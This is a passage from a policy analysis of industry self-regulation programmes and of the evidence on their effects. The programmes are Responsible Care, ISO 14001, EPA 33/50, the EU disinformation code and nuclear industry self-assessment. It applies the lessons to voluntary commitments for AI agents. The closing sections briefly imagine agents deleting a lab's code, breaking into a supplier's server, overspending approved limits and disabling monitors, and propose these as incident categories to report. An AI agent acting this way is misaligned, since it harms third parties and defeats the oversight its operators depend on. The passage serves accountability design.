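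By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, which is debatable for a company with a central engineering team. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by the same researchers, used fewer plants and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither study found that the average member cut its pollution because of the programme.

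Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that it reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Voluntary commitments for AI agents could have similarly uneven results, because a lab has stronger reasons to stop an agent from deleting the lab's own code than to stop it from entering a supplier's server.

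### What outside certification added

By 2002, US law covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). Members could no longer stand out by doing what the law required of everyone. The association therefore replaced the old codes with a management system, and from 2005 required accredited outside auditors to certify it. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

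This change allowed a cleaner test because the new rule applied to all members at once, so none could choose certification only because it was cheap for them. The final version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared changes at members' and non-members' plants, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

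Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require it to meet any emissions limit. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors measured the pollution itself and a regulator punished the worst plants. Responsible Care is therefore a stronger warning about certificates for management systems, such as ISO/IEC 42001, than about certificates that require tests of a product's behaviour.

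### ISO 14001

The results are more encouraging for ISO 14001, a 1996 international standard for environmental management. It also certifies a management system and sets no limit on pollution. Getting a certificate cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and keeping it required yearly audits.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared how much of 2000 and 2001 151 certified US facilities and 3,558 others spent in breach of clean air rules. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for differences in which facilities joined, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about 25 days a year.

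Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities would join, using their inspections, emissions and compliance in 1995 and 1996. Facilities with middling compliance records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. The model also implied that, without the programme, the facilities that joined would have broken the rules more often than similar facilities that didn't join. If that is wrong, the benefit could be much smaller than 25 days.

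They suggest that certification worked in two ways: the management system helped managers who didn't know the rules, and the outside audit discouraged others from knowingly ignoring them. Their data can't separate the two effects.

A facility can also comply better with the law without polluting less. It can break clean air rules by neglecting the procedures in its permit, and a good management system should catch that even if emissions stay the same. Studies disagree about whether certified facilities pollute less. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that they did on average, while Vidovic and colleagues cite a 2005 study by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions. Lim, in a later review, called the literature on voluntary programmes inconclusive.

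### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of certain toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It measured both cuts from 1988 levels, as Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains. A company could therefore count a cut it had made in 1989, before the programme began.

The EPA didn't require outside certification, but anyone could look up a participant's emissions. The agency also promised that joining would be "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that companies that refused would get no extra scrutiny and participants would get no relief from normal enforcement.

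Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical firms joined mainly to gain public recognition and to avoid the cost of future lawsuits and mandatory rules. They also found that participants reduced their toxic releases by more than non-participants did, after correcting for the kinds of firm that joined.

Later studies disagree. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also found faster cuts among participants, but the effect was weaker when they recorded participation by firm, which can count plants that took no part as participants. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also used plant-level data and found the programme ineffective.

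A study of AI commitments would face the same difficulty. If Google signs an accord but applies it to only some of its agents, a comparison of whole companies will understate the accord's effect on those agents.

### The EU's code on disinformation

Disinformation is a closer match to AI than air pollution is, because there are few companies, their products change constantly and there is no agreed way to measure the harm. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Their commitments included acting against fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent, and they reported on their own progress.

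In 2020 the European Commission criticised the code for lacking shared definitions and performance indicators. Without them, the reports were hard to interpret. For example, a platform that removes twice as many fake accounts as last year may be trying harder or just have more fake accounts to remove.

A stronger code followed in 2022, with 34 signatories, more detailed commitments and more reporting. Twitter left in May 2023, which showed how little a voluntary code can do to keep a company that wants to leave. The EU's Digital Services Act still applied to Twitter, however, and in July 2025 the code became part of the Act's enforcement system. The largest platforms that sign the code now face yearly independent audits of their commitments.

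It is hard to tell whether the code reduced disinformation. Most of the largest platforms joined at first, so there were few similar companies to compare them with, and the platforms held most of the data. The EU did build on the code when it wrote binding rules, much as California built on the Seoul frameworks.

### When companies follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked when a promise to police oneself leads to real changes. They studied US facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and found three patterns:

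- Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment.
- Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

The first two findings are consistent if surveillance and threats work differently. Frequent inspections make a broken promise more likely to be noticed, whereas an explicit threat may attract companies that sign only to make the threat go away. For example, a lab that promised better monitoring during a prosecutor's investigation might lose interest once the investigation closed.

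The third finding counts against using voluntary promises to reform the worst companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

America's nuclear industry had strong enforcement behind its self-regulation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses its members' plants. The institute had twice passed its assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research they cite, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His judgement rests on a detailed case study with no comparison group of plants outside the scheme.

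King drew similar conclusions from wider research. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that effective programmes have outside pressure from campaigners or governments, clear and impartial checks, and a way to revise their rules.

### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Outside certification | Public data on results | Expulsion | Threat of law | Main result |
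|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Yes, because the law required plants to report emissions | Possible, but not used | Some; the industry feared stricter rules after Bhopal | No reduction in pollution, perhaps an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes, of management systems | Yes | Possible on paper | Law already covered most of the original activities | No detectable effect of certification on emissions or accidents |
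| ISO 14001 in the US | Yes, with yearly audits | Emissions and violations, but not audit results | No clear penalty for breaking the standard | Strong; regulators already enforced clean air law | About 25 fewer days a year in breach; mixed evidence on emissions |
| 33/50 | No | Yes | No | Some; firms hoped to avoid future rules | Studies disagree |
| EU disinformation code | Not at first; audits of the largest platforms from 2025 | Mostly companies' own reports | Not used; companies could leave | Grew with the Digital Services Act | Unclear, for lack of a comparison group and a shared measure |
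| Nuclear power institute | No, but the industry body assessed plants | Limited | It could turn to the regulator instead | Very strong | Lower accident risk, according to a case study |

No single feature explains the results. Responsible Care had public emissions data from the start and outside certification later, but neither was enough. Only the nuclear institute had a regulator that could close a plant, but it differed from the other programmes in many other ways.

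Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord will let its members write their own standards and doesn't provide for expelling them. It does require an outside auditor from the start, which Responsible Care took about 15 years to do. But if the labs don't publish the findings, the audits could become another way to hide poor performance.

### How AI agents differ from chemical plants

**The small number of AI labs** is partly an advantage. Six labs can watch one another more easily than 160 chemical firms could, and each has a large stake in the industry's reputation. Nuclear power had few companies too, but regulation meant they competed less fiercely than AI labs do, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs was less likely to lose customers to a rival. Deployers don't have the advantage of small numbers, because any shop can run a refund agent and no trade association could keep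 track of every shop that does.

Evidence goes out of date when the product changes. A chemical plant may run for years between major equipment changes, so a yearly emissions figure describes something fairly stable. An agent can change several times in a month, so a three-year certificate like Responsible Care's would be useless as evidence of its behaviour, and even ISO 14001's yearly audits would be too infrequent.

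Measuring harm is the hardest problem. To add up the harm from different chemicals, King and Lenox used the EPA's thresholds for reporting spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. No similar standard exists for comparing the harms AI agents cause, such as 1,000 wrong refunds of $40 and one break-in at a supplier's server.

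A voluntary programme for agents could start with a few events that are easier to define, such as entering another organisation's system without permission, spending more than an approved limit, or disabling a monitor. The rules would first have to define what counts as one event. Each company would then report how many events occurred in each category and how many sessions its agents ran, keeping the categories separate until someone could justify adding them up.

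Definitions were a problem even in the chemical data. The EPA asked plants to report their output as a ratio of the previous year's. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Careful reporting can also distort a comparison by making the companies that do it look worse, as happens with the incidents that AI labs publish. King and Lenox worried that Responsible Care members might have seemed dirtier partly because they reported more carefully. The law at least required reports from both members and non-members, and King and Lenox noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. For AI agents, researchers would need to check every company's reports against a random sample of its logs, including at companies that had made no commitments.
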